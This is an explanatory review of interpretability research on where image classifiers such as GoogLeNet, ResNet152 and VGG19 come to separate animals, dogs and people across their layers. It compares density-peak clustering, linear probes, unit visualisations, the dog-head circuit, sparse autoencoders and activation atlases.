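The 2020 paper covered only ResNets and VGG networks. For the thesis, Doimo repeated the neighbour measurement on ten pretrained networks, including GoogLeNet. In all ten, the share of neighbours from the same class rose substantially only near the output. The rise tended to come later and more abruptly in deeper networks, so one would expect a fairly gentle rise in GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers. Doimo presents the GoogLeNet result as a curve and doesn't name the module where the rise begins.

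This measurement used the 300 single classes, so a Samoyed whose 30 nearest neighbours were all keeshonds, another fluffy breed, would score zero even though the layer had grouped similar dogs together. The late rise in GoogLeNet is therefore evidence only about single classes such as breeds. Running the same calculation with group labels would show whether dogs or animals as a group have neighbours of their own kind in much earlier layers.

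### When the peaks split in ResNet152 and VGG19

Doimo traced the density peaks through the layers of ResNet152. The table gives the neighbourhood overlap and the adjusted Rand index, both for the 300 individual classes.

| Layer | Main peaks | Overlap | Rand index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Two, roughly light and dark pictures | near 0 | – |
| 34 | One | near 0 | – |
| 97 | Two, one mostly animals and one mostly artefacts | near 0 | 0 |
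| 142 | The same two, with 97% of all images | 0.10 | 0 |
| 145 | Small groups of similar classes begin to split off | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | More groups, and some single classes | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | Many single classes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Output | Roughly one peak per class | 0.83 | 0.55–0.6 |

The first structure in the table is a division of the pixels into a light group and a dark group, which is unrelated to the categories. The early layers remove this division before the network builds a more useful one. Animals and artefacts then separate at about 64% of the network's depth, but most single classes do so only in the last 7%.

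Each of the two large peaks contains a substantial mix of animals and artefacts. Their adjusted Rand index with the animal and artefact labels never exceeds 0.22. If two equally large clusters each contained 73% of one kind and 27% of the other, the index would be about 0.21, so roughly a quarter of the images are probably in the wrong peak. The peaks may partly reflect something that often accompanies animals, such as an outdoor background.

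At layer 145, Doimo's examples include a peak for arachnids, one for cars such as convertibles and minivans, and one for similar-looking dogs such as Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows. None of the examples is a peak containing all the dogs, so dogs may never form a cluster of their own, and may instead go from being part of the animal cluster to forming several clusters of similar breeds.

Dogs do form a group in a looser sense at the output. Doimo joined the final peaks step by step, starting with those separated by the shallowest dips. Among the animals, this produced a tree that divided mammals from other animals, with recognisable branches for dogs, reptiles, birds and insects. Similar dog breeds joined first. The broad division therefore remains after the splitting, in how the many small clusters are arranged.

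VGG19 is a better guide to GoogLeNet because its depth, 19 layers, is closer to GoogLeNet's. Its density has a single peak through most of the convolutional layers. Agreement with the animal and artefact labels starts to rise after layer 12 and is highest at layer 15, where one cluster of 29,480 images is 70% animals and another of 42,225 is 57% objects. The last three layers break these clusters into smaller ones. If GoogLeNet followed the same proportions, its broad clusters would form around modules 4d and 4e, but this is a guess, because Doimo reports no density peaks for GoogLeNet.

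The exact layer also depends on the threshold for a dip. In VGG19, a pooling step after layer 15 brings the two broad clusters closer together without mixing their images. The dip between them becomes too shallow to meet the threshold, so the method merges them. Someone reading only the Rand index would conclude that the network had lost the distinction between animals and objects at that point.

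AlexNet, which has eight layers, shows no clear split at any depth. Peaks develop from layer 5 onwards, but they mix many classes, and even at the output the index for single classes is only 0.05. So not every image classifier shows a late split followed by one cluster per class.

The number of classes also affects the depth at which categories begin to cluster. In ResNet152, the neighbourhood overlap began to rise at layer 34 on CIFAR-10, which has small images and only ten classes, compared with layer 142 on ImageNet. Layer numbers from ImageNet therefore apply to networks trained to separate 1,000 classes, many of them closely related.

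### Groups among averages

Groups are easier to see if each class is averaged first. Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2016), in *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics*, did this with a pretrained GoogLeNet and 20,000 validation images. They recorded the outputs of the 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions in all nine modules and joined these 27 sets of values into one vector of over a million numbers per image. They then averaged the vectors of each class, using 11 to 32 images per class, and scaled the values layer by layer so that no layer dominated.

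The team measured the angles between the 1,000 class vectors and drew a flat map that preserved the distances between them as closely as possible. The only gap visible at first sight separated living things from everything else. Mushrooms, salmon and horses were all on the living side, although they share few obvious visual features. The mistakes included lobster, dragonfly and baseball player, which fell on the non-living side, and snorkel and dog sled, which fell on the living side. Coral reef was also on the living side, although WordNet doesn't count it as a living thing.

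The 118 classes that the team counted as dogs, from Chihuahuas to Great Danes, also lay together on the map. Wheeled vehicles formed a looser group, and all except the snowmobile were in the same quarter of the map.

The method used the 1,000 class labels to decide which images to average, though it was not given the broader labels "living thing" or "dog". Averaging 20 independent images shrinks their random variation by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so class averages can show a clear gap even where the individual images overlap. The team also judged the gap by eye on a two-dimensional map. These results are good evidence that GoogLeNet arranges its classes by kind, but weaker evidence that individual photographs of living things form a cluster.

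The joined vectors also can't show at which layer the categories separate. If each layer's part of the vector has the same length, the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the 27 similarities at the separate layers. A small difference at every layer can therefore produce the same gap in the joined map as a large difference at a few late layers.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also compared three parts of the network. For each class, they ranked the other 999 classes by how close their vectors were and by how close they were in WordNet, then correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.36 for modules 3a and 3b, 0.46 for 4a to 4e, and 0.41 for 5a and 5b. The middle modules alone did as well as all nine together. This suggests that some grouping by kind is already present in modules 3a and 3b, but the team warns against treating the figures as definitive, and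 the figures are averages over the whole WordNet tree. A correlation of 0.36 could come from a good separation of living things, a good grouping of dogs, or both.

*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) reached a similar result for three categories. It compared the activation vectors of 100 pictures each of cats, dogs and cars at the last layer before the classifier in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. Pictures were closer to others of their own kind than to the other two kinds by Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance (the last of which allows for the spread within each class). Cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars.

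The team also compared the pattern of activity across units. They rescaled each vector to sum to one, so that each value was a unit's share of the total, and averaged the vectors in each category into what they call a blueprint. They measured how much these patterns differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two patterns are identical. The divergence was lowest between a picture and its own category's blueprint. Cats and dogs again had the most similar blueprints.

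The cats and dogs appear to come from one online collection and the cars from another, so differences in photographic style could account for some of the extra distance to cars. The distances are also averages, so a smaller average distance within a category doesn't mean there is a gap between categories. The measurements cover only one layer, at the end of the network, where they confirm the expected order but don't show where it arises. Ponde and colleagues call their findings indicative rather than conclusive.

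Their networks gave much less consistent patterns for rangoli, South Asian floor decorations that have no ImageNet class, than for cats, dogs and cars. The activation vectors for rangoli were widely scattered, even though a person can recognise rangoli as one kind of thing. If that holds generally, a category without its own class may not form a compact cluster, even when a probe can identify it.

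### Branches inside GoogLeNet's layers

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) provide the most direct look at groups within single GoogLeNet layers with *TopoAct*, a program that draws activation vectors as a branching graph. They ran 300,000 ImageNet images, 300 per class, through the network and took each image's activation vector at one random position, excluding the edges of the grid. Each vector therefore describes a patch of the picture, such as a paw or an eye, rather than the whole animal.

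The method, called mapper, first calculates each vector's length, which measures how strongly the patch activates the layer overall. It divides the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals and groups nearby vectors within each interval into clusters. Each cluster becomes a node in the graph. Because the intervals overlap, two clusters can share a vector, and mapper draws a line between any two that do. A branch appears where one cluster connects to two chains that don't connect to each other. Mapper forms its clusters in the original space, whereas activation atlases flatten the vectors onto a map before grouping them.

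At 4c, one branch separates animal legs from what look like human faces. The node where it begins contains 381 vectors, and its most common classes are rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig. One chain leads to clusters dominated by dog breeds and horses, and feature visualisations of their average vectors resemble legs. Along the other chain, the visualisations resemble distorted human faces. Its class names have little to do with people, but the most common classes all contain pictures with people in them, mostly with close-ups of faces.

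This is some evidence that patches showing people differ from patches showing dogs by layer 4c, eight or nine layers before the output. But the chains also differ in body part, so they don't cleanly compare the two categories. A fairer test would compare human faces with dog faces, or human legs with dog legs.

At layer 5a, a node of 398 vectors that mixes birds and dogs, including oystercatchers and Brittany spaniels, branches into two chains. One leads to bird faces in profile, with an eye and a beak, and the other to mammal faces with eyes and snouts. The mammal chain contains dog breeds, wolves and foxes together, so this branch separates birds from mammals but not dogs from their closest relatives.

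The graph for 4d contains a loop rather than a branch. Six connected clusters, all dominated by dog breeds and foxes, show fur, the area around the nose, ears, and eyes and noses. One of the six also includes Siamese cats and hogs. At this layer, patches from the same dog can lie in different clusters, and a dog's ear may be closer to a fox's ear than to the dog's own fur. A search for a single dog cluster would therefore miss this arrangement.

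Rathore and colleagues checked the branch at 4c with principal component analysis, which plots points along the directions in which they vary most. A plot of all 300,000 vectors showed no branch. When they restricted the plot to about 86,000 vectors in the surrounding region, the two chains separated from their neighbours. The branch therefore seems real, but it is confined to a small part of the layer.

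It is less certain where the branches first appear, because Rathore and colleagues found them in layers 4c and 5a but did not show that they are missing one module earlier. The graphs also depend on the settings. The bird and mammal branch comes from a graph that treats vectors within a fixed distance of 1,000 as neighbours, although a procedure that adapts this distance to each layer set it to 790 for 5a. Rathore and colleagues warn that users could adjust the settings until they see what they hope to see, and say that further work is needed to establish how stable the branches are when the images change.

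In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, horses and deer branched clearly only in the last layer examined. This fits Doimo's finding that similar classes split late, though horses and deer are just one hand-picked pair.

### Why a probe succeeds before clusters form

Doimo ran both methods on the same layers of ResNet152, which is the best test of whether they conflict. Using the same 90,000 images, Doimo trained linear probes on five sixths and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose almost linearly with depth, both for the 300 classes and for animals against objects, so it was already rising in layers where the density had only one peak.

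The two methods agree better on where the broad split between animals and objects is complete. The probe for that split stopped improving at about layer 124. According to Doimo, this is also about where the peaks first show measurable agreement with the animal and object labels, although two large peaks are already visible at layer 97. For the 300 classes, the probe reached its best accuracy after layer 151, when the single-class clusters had mostly formed. The clusters appear later than the first probe results mostly because they form near the end of the separation, which the probes detect from its start.

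A probe can classify most images correctly even when the two groups form a single density peak. Suppose two equally large groups have the same bell-shaped spread, with their means Δ standard deviations apart in the direction that best separates them. A probe using the best straight boundary classifies a share Φ(Δ/2) of the images correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The combined density has two peaks only if Δ is greater than 2, and at Δ = 2 the probe's accuracy is 84%. The clustering method requires a peak to be 3.2 times as dense as the dip, which happens when Δ is about 3.9 and the probe's accuracy is about 97%.

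Real activation vectors are not this regular, as the impure peaks in ResNet152 show. But the calculation explains why a probe can work well on a layer whose activations still look like a single cloud. With an 80% threshold, the two groups would count as separable under a probe before any dip in density appeared between them.

Comparing nearest neighbours with class labels has another problem in the middle layers. At layer 34 of ResNet152, a few very simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on a plain background, become neighbours of almost every image. One was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. If such pictures take up places in most neighbourhoods, the overlap with the class labels must stay low, even if the layer contains useful information about the classes. A trained probe can give no weight to whatever makes these pictures central.

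Real networks can also show the intermediate case from the two-unit example, in which neighbours are ordered but don't form clusters. Doimo examined iGPT, a network trained to generate images without labels. At layer 20, an image shared its class with 35% of its nearest neighbours, about a hundred times the chance level, but the Rand index was close to zero. In VGG19, about 60% of the images were still in large clusters of several classes at the output, although the network correctly classifies 74% of validation images into 1,000 classes.

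Clusters don't always lag behind the probe. In a vision transformer, Doimo found that the peaks began to match the animal and object labels at about block 7 of 24, while the probe for those labels kept improving until about block 11. A few compact groups of animals can split off while most images are still mixed together, and the probe then keeps improving on the rest.

None of this supports the finding by Alsallakh and colleagues that early layers separate broad groups almost as well as the output. Doimo's probe for animals and objects in ResNet152 reached its best accuracy about four fifths of the way through the network, consistent with the steady climb that Eberhardt and colleagues found. The late rise in GoogLeNet's neighbourhood overlap is compatible with a probe separating animals from objects fairly well in modules 4a to 4e, but it doesn't show that a probe would succeed at module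 3a.

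## Where do animal faces and dogs appear?

GoogLeNet has units for parts of animals many layers before it can classify the animal. Some units in module 3a, four or five layers from the pixels, respond to eyes. Units for fur and very small heads appear in 3b, units for dog heads facing one way in 4a, and units for dog heads facing either way in 4b, about halfway through the network. Researchers found most of these units by looking at pictures that activate them. This method describes each module in more detail than a probe does, but it rarely provides an accuracy figure.

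### From textures to snouts

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* names a few example units for most modules and describes the ones in 3a and 3b as textures. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families and found simple shapes and animal parts among them. The table combines the two sources. Its second column gives the width of the largest image patch that can affect a single value in the module, calculated from the filter sizes.

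| Module | Widest patch (pixels) | Animal units named | Other units named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3a | 59 × 59 | Eyes, early forms of fur | Curves, small circles, triangles |
| 3b | 91 × 91 | Fur lying in one direction, whiskers, very small heads | Object boundaries, spirals |
| 4a | 171 × 171 | Dog eyes, birds | Bookshelves, text and rivets |
| 4b | Whole image | – | Architecture, trees, billiard balls |
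| 4c | Whole image | Dogs on leashes | Palm trees, wheels, houses |
| 4d | Whole image | Dog snouts, primates, snake heads | Restaurant dishes |
| 4e | Whole image | Cat fur, turtle shells | Ice cream and bread, sombreros |
| 5a | Whole image | – | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | Whole image | – | – |

The named examples are a small selection, so an empty cell doesn't mean that a module has no animal units. Module 4b, for example, has several units for dog heads.

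Part of this order follows from the geometry. A value at 3a depends on at most 7% of the image's area, which is enough for an eye or some fur. A 3a unit therefore can't detect the outline of a dog filling the picture, however it is trained. At 3b, the patch of image a value depends on is large enough for a small head, and the early head units there detect small heads. The pooling step before 4a nearly doubles the width of the patch, and *Feature Visualization* notes a significant increase in complexity at 4a.

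Some units at 4c respond only to dogs on leashes, so they detect a typical scene as much as an animal. At 4d, units become specific to one kind of snout, but *Feature Visualization* reports that units reacting to several unrelated things also first appear there. Many units at 4e distinguish between animal species. Others respond to several objects that usually look alike, such as satellite dishes and sombreros. By 5b, most of the optimised images are collages without a recognisable subject.

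### How a unit gets its label

Researchers usually label a unit by looking at feature visualisations and at ImageNet photographs that activate it. For *An Overview of Early Vision*, they also looked at which earlier units feed into a unit and which later units use it. They spent anything from a few minutes to a whole article on each unit, and they describe the families they grouped units into as ad hoc. In slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units quite well.

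A unit labeled as an animal detector may detect only part of the animal. Net Dissect, which automatically matches units to annotated objects, matched unit 372 in 3b to cats, but according to *An Overview of Early Vision*, the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing left. If the label were right, GoogLeNet would have a cat detector by layer 7.

A unit's label can also be incomplete. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes unit 55 in 4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so the mixture is not explained by a shared shape. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activate the unit most strongly might see one of these subjects and miss the others. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, guards against this by sampling photographs at ten levels of activation,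 from weak to strong.

Unit 409 in 4b is active for photographs of dogs, and Olah asks in his slides whether it detects heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The photographs can't show which, because the three nearly always occur together. The optimised image has a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which suggests that the unit responds to the combination.

*Zoom In* lists seven tests for a unit's label, including drawn stimuli, rotated photographs and a replacement unit with weights set by hand. The team applied all seven to curve detectors. Some take much more work for a dog head, though a 3D model of a dog could be rendered from many angles. The published evidence for dog units is therefore mostly pictures and weights. It doesn't include the share of non-dog pictures that activate each unit, which is needed to compare a unit with a probe.

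### An eye unit at 3a

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) contains the earliest report of an animal part in GoogLeNet. Its method, prediction difference analysis, hides a small part of a photograph and measures how much a unit's activity changes. The method fills the hidden part with plausible pixels because a grey square would add a new object to the picture.

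The procedure takes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels inside a larger one of 14 by 14. A statistical model predicts the inner pixels from the surrounding ones, and the method draws ten versions of the inner patch from that model. If z(x) is the unit's value for the original image and x₁ to x₁₀ are the altered images, the relevance of the patch is

z(x) − (z(x₁) + … + z(x₁₀)) / 10.

A positive result means the original patch raised the unit's activity. The method repeats this for every position of the patch and gives each pixel the average result over all patches that contained it. For a whole channel, it averages these maps over all positions in the grid. Analysing one photograph with GoogLeNet took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor.

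At 3a, one channel responded mostly to the eyes of animals and another mostly to the background. 3a is at layers 4–5 of 22, earlier than the middle of the network, where Zintgraf and colleagues place it.

It is less clear that the unit detects eyes in particular. Zintgraf and colleagues chose the published examples from a small set of images, and in a close-up of an animal the eye is often the most distinct dark circle. *An Overview of Early Vision* lists small circles and eyes side by side at 3a and describes how the network builds both from curves and tiny circles in the previous layer. So some 3a units respond to eyes, but the examples can't show how often the same units respond to buttons, wheels or coins.

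Only a few channels in layer 5b responded to a photograph of a tabby cat, which Zintgraf and colleagues take as a sign that the units are highly specialised. This result is compatible with the meaningless collages in *Feature Visualization*, because a unit can be inactive for nearly all pictures and still respond to two or three unrelated subjects.

### Why the eye comes so long before the animal

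Eyes are small and look much the same across animals, so a few layers of small filters can detect them. But an eye-like circle is weak evidence of an animal. Suppose an eye unit is active for 60% of animal pictures and 20% of artefact pictures. Animals make up 45% of the two groups combined, so the unit being active raises the probability of an animal only from 45% to 71%.

The evidence gets stronger when a later layer combines several parts. If a fur unit and a snout unit were each as informative as the eye unit, and the three were independent within each group, the probability with all three active would be 96%. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, or equivalently adds to the log odds, so a unit or a linear probe can combine them with a weighted sum. Real animal parts tend to appear together, so the gain is smaller in practice. Still, the example fits the gradual rise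 in probe accuracy that Eberhardt and colleagues found for animals in related networks, as each layer adds parts and combinations of parts that are not conclusive on their own.

Nearly all dogs have eyes, fur and a snout, so detecting these three parts would hardly help to identify the breed. Breeds differ in features such as the length of the snout or the colour of the fur, and the network has to detect those differences after, or alongside, the parts.

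Zintgraf and colleagues found something similar at the end of AlexNet when they mapped which areas of a photograph supported each of the three highest-scoring classes. Before the softmax step, the maps for different dog breeds looked very similar because the same features supported each breed. After softmax, where a gain for one class is a loss for the others, the maps looked quite different. In a photograph of an elephant, the ears distinguished the top three classes, which were all kinds of elephant.

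### The dog-head circuit

*Zoom In* traces dog heads through four layers of GoogLeNet, from 3b to 4c, by reading the weights between units. Activity in an earlier unit raises a later unit's value if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues call such a set of units and weights a circuit. This circuit handles left-facing and right-facing heads in two mirrored pathways.

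The circuit starts at 3b with units 303 and 404. *Zoom In* identifies them by picture, but they are presumably among the fur detectors that *An Overview of Early Vision* describes at the same layer. These detectors respond to fur that runs or parts in a particular direction. Each combines simpler fur units from 3a, arranged so that their directions converge.

At 4a, the circuit has units for heads facing a particular way. Two of them, 222 and 308, feed a mirrored pair of 4b units, 429 and 443, which respond to a head together with a neck. Each connection is a small grid of weights that encodes position, so each 4b unit responds to a head only on the correct side of the neck.

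At each step, the left-facing pathway has negative weights to the right-facing one and the other way round. In a simplified version, let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place in the image. With equal and opposite weights, and negative values set to zero as usual, the two units compute

left = max(0, L − R) and right = max(0, R − L).

If L is 10 and R is 2, the left unit has a value of 8 and the right unit has a value of 0, so the inhibition has completely removed the weaker signal.

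The network then joins the two cases. Unit 418 in 4b receives positive input from 4a units for both directions, including 222 and 308. In the simplified version, a unit that adds left and right has a value of 8 for a clear head facing either way and 0 for a jumble in which L and R are both 10. A unit that added L and R directly would have values of 12 for the clear heads and 20 for the jumble, so it would respond most strongly to the picture least like a dog. Olah and colleagues describe the circuit as having only some properties of the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The real weights are less tidy than those in the simplified version.

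The joining step also depends on position. Left-facing and right-facing heads activate unit 418 in areas that extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snout is at the same point in both cases. The circuit's last two units, 254 and 407 in 4c, presumably join the two head-with-neck pathways in the same way.

Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this arrangement, because a unit that ignored the positions of eyes, fur and snout would have been much simpler. They add that parts of a head also influence the later head units more directly, without passing through the left and right pathways. Their diagrams also simplify the weights. Many connections consist of two convolutions in a row, and for the published weights they multiply the two together, ignoring the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

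One experiment went beyond reading weights by removing the right-facing head-with-neck unit. According to Olah's slides, this caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slides don't give the number of pictures or the size of the effect. If the result holds up, the unit contributes to classification rather than merely correlating with it.

In the circuit, a unit that detects dog heads largely regardless of which way they face appears at layers 10–11 of 22. That is earlier than the clusters of similar dog breeds that Doimo found close to the output of ResNet152, but one unit for dog heads doesn't make dogs separable as a group. The unit may also respond to wolves and foxes, and it is of little use when a dog's head is out of view.

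### Features spread over several units

Single units become a less reliable guide to what the network detects in the later modules. *Zoom In* describes a car unit in 4c whose signal spreads, in 4d, over several units that mainly detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition. According to the paper, it saves units, and the network can still recover both subjects because dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place. A researcher who labels the 4d units by the photographs that activate them most would find dogs and miss the cars.

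A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo such mixtures. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activity across many units, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in x. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so the autoencoder has to describe every patch of an image with a few features out of thousands.

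Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of GoogLeNet, mainly to study curves. Unit 376 in 3b responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into two features with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. So 3b may represent fur more cleanly than its individual units do. Gorton presents such cases as examples and does not try to show how common they are. In separate work on 5b, also from 2024, Gorton found interpretable features among the units that respond to several things, which suggests that the collages in *Feature Visualization* come at least partly from looking at one unit at a time.

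*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025), apparently the latest study of this kind on GoogLeNet, covers the modules in between. Bozoukov investigated whether the parallel branches of a module specialise in different subjects, and trained an autoencoder on each whole layer from 4a to 4e. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer has channels, or 8,448 for 4d. For every patch, it kept the 32 strongest features and set the rest to zero. The training data, about a billion vectors per autoencoder, came from the ten positions in each ImageNet picture with the largest activation vectors. This selection saves computation on backgrounds but may make animals look more prominent in the layer than they are.

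From 4b to 4e, the features concentrated in the 5×5 branch mostly concerned animals. At 4b they responded to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left or standing on the right side of the picture. At 4c some responded to poses and others to animals more generally, and at 4d and 4e they seemed specific to species or dog breeds. The 5×5 branch of 4a seemed to specialise in complex geometric shapes instead. The colour features at 4d were in the 1×1 branch, which makes sense because a colour can be read from one position, while a pose depends on how parts are arranged over a wider area.

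The dog-head circuit fits this division. If channels are numbered in the order in which a module joins its branches (1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling), the 5×5 branch of 4b has channels 384 to 447. All six of the circuit's 4b units are in that range, although the branch has only an eighth of the module's channels. The circuit's 4a units are all in the 3×3 branch, which is consistent with Bozoukov's finding that the 5×5 branch of 4a isn't mainly about animals.

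Bozoukov reports that the 5×5 units account for 40% to 60% of the norm, or length, of the animal-part features at 4d, and concludes that this branch represents most of them. The strength of this concentration is hard to judge because the paper doesn't specify whether the figures are ratios of ordinary Euclidean lengths or of squared lengths. The branch has 64 of the module's 528 channels, so a feature spread evenly over all channels would have 12% of its squared length in the branch, or √(64/528) = 35% of its ordinary length. If the figures refer to squared lengths, the concentration is strong. If they refer to ordinary lengths, a share of 40% is only slightly more than an even spread.

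Bozoukov also traced a circuit from 4b to 4d. For each step, he removed the activation vector most closely related to a feature, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the feature most similar to that vector. Two 4b features, for animals facing left and animals facing right, led to one 4c feature. The paper describes this feature in one place as animal faces and in another as animals near the bottom of the picture. The 4c feature led to three 4d features, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs.

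Bozoukov finds the same pattern as *Zoom In* in the same network using a different method, with two directions first and then a joint feature. Bozoukov also finds a later stage, in which a general animal feature feeds into features for particular kinds of dog. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full catalogue, so the progression from poses to breeds may not hold for all the features.

### How many units respond to dogs?

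The best-known count of dog units comes from VGG-S, a shallower network than GoogLeNet. The count, in the 2016 blog post *Peeking inside Convnets*, is based on optimised images for the units in the last of the network's five convolutional layers. About 50 of the 512 units seemed to detect dog-related features, and only one clearly detected cats.

The number of dog units is close to proportional to the number of dog classes, though the author found it surprisingly large. Dog breeds make up 12% of the 1,000 classes, and the 50 dog units are just under 10% of the 512. The same proportion would give two or three units for the five classes of domestic cat. The count can't show whether dogs receive more or fewer units than their share, because it rests on one person's judgement of pictures and many of the other units detect textures or simple shapes that are also useful for dogs.

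The same technique worked less well on module 4c of GoogLeNet. The centre of each image usually showed what the unit detects, but the edges filled with random detail, including the dog-like slugs known from DeepDream. The author tentatively suggests that each layer discards details such as pose and lighting, so an optimisation running backwards through many layers has to generate new ones. Counting dog units by eye would therefore be less reliable for GoogLeNet than for VGG-S.

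Malakhova (2018), in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, counted selective units in VGG-16 using their responses to 300 photographs of dogs, human faces, cars, and objects that happen to look like faces. For each unit, Malakhova took the channel's highest value for each picture, rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1, and calculated each category's share of the total. A unit active only for dogs would score 1 for dogs.

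Dog units outnumbered face units, as Malakhova had expected from the mix of classes in ImageNet. Among the convolutional layers, the last four contained significant numbers of category-specific units, whereas many units in the lower layers responded to cars and to the face-like objects. Most of the face units were in the fully connected layers near the output.

The size of the difference is uncertain. Malakhova gives a threshold of 0.01 for calling a unit selective, but with four equally large categories, a unit with no preference would score about 0.25 for each. The threshold therefore can't be a minimum score, and may be the permitted distance from a perfect score of 1. The set of categories also favours dogs. Dogs were the only nonhuman animals in the test, so a unit that responds to fur in general, or to cats and bears as much as to dogs, would count as a dog unit.

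## How do people separate when almost no class names them?

In GoogLeNet, people seem to become separable from animals at module 4b (layers 10–11 of 22), where units for dog heads facing either way also appear. The labels don't require this separation, since only three of the 1,000 classes name a kind of person. The main evidence is activation atlases from 2019, which map what each layer computes for a million patches of photographs. They show a region for people but don't measure how accurately people can be separated from animals. The most likely explanation is that people appear in a large share of the training pictures, and their presence helps predict the right label.

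### People in the training images

Yang and colleagues counted the faces in all 1,431,093 images of the ImageNet contest by running Amazon's face detector and paying online workers to correct its results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images. Each of the three person classes has fewer than 1,500 images, so together they can account for at most about 2% of the images with faces. Nearly all the faces therefore belong to people in pictures labeled as something else, such as a barber chair or a beer bottle.

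Human faces appear in 17% of the images, more than the roughly 12% that have a dog label. The share of images with people must be even higher, since counting faces misses people facing away and pictures that show only hands or legs.

The count has some errors. In 50 pictures of gorillas, the detector mistook 32 animal faces for human ones, and seven of these mistakes remained after workers corrected the data. In 20 classes that Yang and colleagues picked for their difficulty, the corrected data still had an average of 1.25 false faces and 0.95 missed faces per 50 images. The error rate for the whole dataset should be much lower.

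The share of images with a face varies widely between classes, from 97.5% for bridegrooms to 0.1% for the rock beauty, a tropical fish. In 106 classes, more than half the images have a face. The first three columns of the table come from Yang and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from their counts.

| Group | Classes | Images in the group with a face | Group's share of all images | Group's share of images with a face |
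| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | 49 | 58.9% | 4.4% | 15.1% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 47.6% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 44 | 35.3% | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Birds | 59 | 1.7% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Insects | 27 | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

If a picture contains a face, the probability that its label is a piece of clothing rises from 4.4% to 15.1%, and the probability that it is a bird falls to a tenth of what it was. Detecting faces can therefore help a network make better guesses about many classes, even though "face" is not one of the labels.

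### How to make an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, introduced the method and applied it to GoogLeNet. An atlas for one layer takes five steps:

1. Run a million randomly chosen training images through the network up to that layer. At 4c, each image produces a 14 by 14 grid of activation vectors, with 512 values in each vector.
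2. Keep one vector per image, from a random position away from the edges.
3. Arrange the million vectors on a plane with UMAP, a program that tries to keep vectors close together on the plane if they were close together in the original space.
4. Divide the plane into a grid of cells and average the vectors in each cell.
5. Generate a feature visualisation of each average and draw it in its cell.

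In the last step, an optimiser looks for an image whose activation vector h points in the same direction as the cell's average v. It maximises

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which is the dot product of h and v multiplied by the n-th power of the cosine of the angle between them. With the dot product alone, an image could score well by activating the layer very strongly in only roughly the right direction. The extra factor makes that harder. If n is 2, a vector at 60 degrees to v keeps only a quarter of its dot product.

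The team also labels each cell with the class it supports most. For a vector h and a class c, they calculate h · ∇ₕ logit_c, where logit_c is the network's score for the class before softmax. This means multiplying each unit's value by the rate at which the class score changes as that unit's value increases, and adding up the products. They average the results over all the vectors in the cell. The method treats the rest of the network as linear, which is accurate at 5b and increasingly rough in earlier layers. In the earliest layers the results are so small that the top class is fairly arbitrary, and even at 4c the team calls some labels chaotic.

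### People in the atlases from 4a to 4e

At 4a, the atlas has a vague mammal area. Carter's Google Research post of the same title (2019) describes this area as dog and primate faces that gradually merge. At 4b, animals and people are separate, with some fruit and other food between them. At 4c, the regions become narrower and more distinct, like small peninsulas, and they keep specialising at 4d and 4e.

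Carter and colleagues describe the atlas for 4c in the most detail. Animal heads are at the top left, and they look more like collections of general mammal parts, such as eyes, fur and noses, than particular species. Below them come fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet, and then ground with no animals. People are on the opposite side, above a region for text. Within the people region, the team could trace a path from a single person to a crowd. The skin colour in the visualisations is fairly uniform, which they suspect reflects the training images.

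The class names on the people cells refer to things people use, such as hammers and flutes; clothes, such as bow ties and maillots (a kind of swimsuit); and activities, such as basketball. Yang and colleagues found many faces in classes like these.

The step from 4a to 4b is tentative because it is a judgement from two pictures. UMAP arranges each layer from scratch, so similar features can land in different places on the two maps. The result also depends on UMAP's settings and the size of the cells. A region for people could be missing at 4a because the layer doesn't separate them, or because the layout scattered them among other things. Carter and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also tried several clustering algorithms but rejected them because the resulting images were harder to interpret. Ease of interpretation is a sensible criterion for a tool meant for exploring a network,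 but it doesn't show that the flat map is more faithful to the layer.

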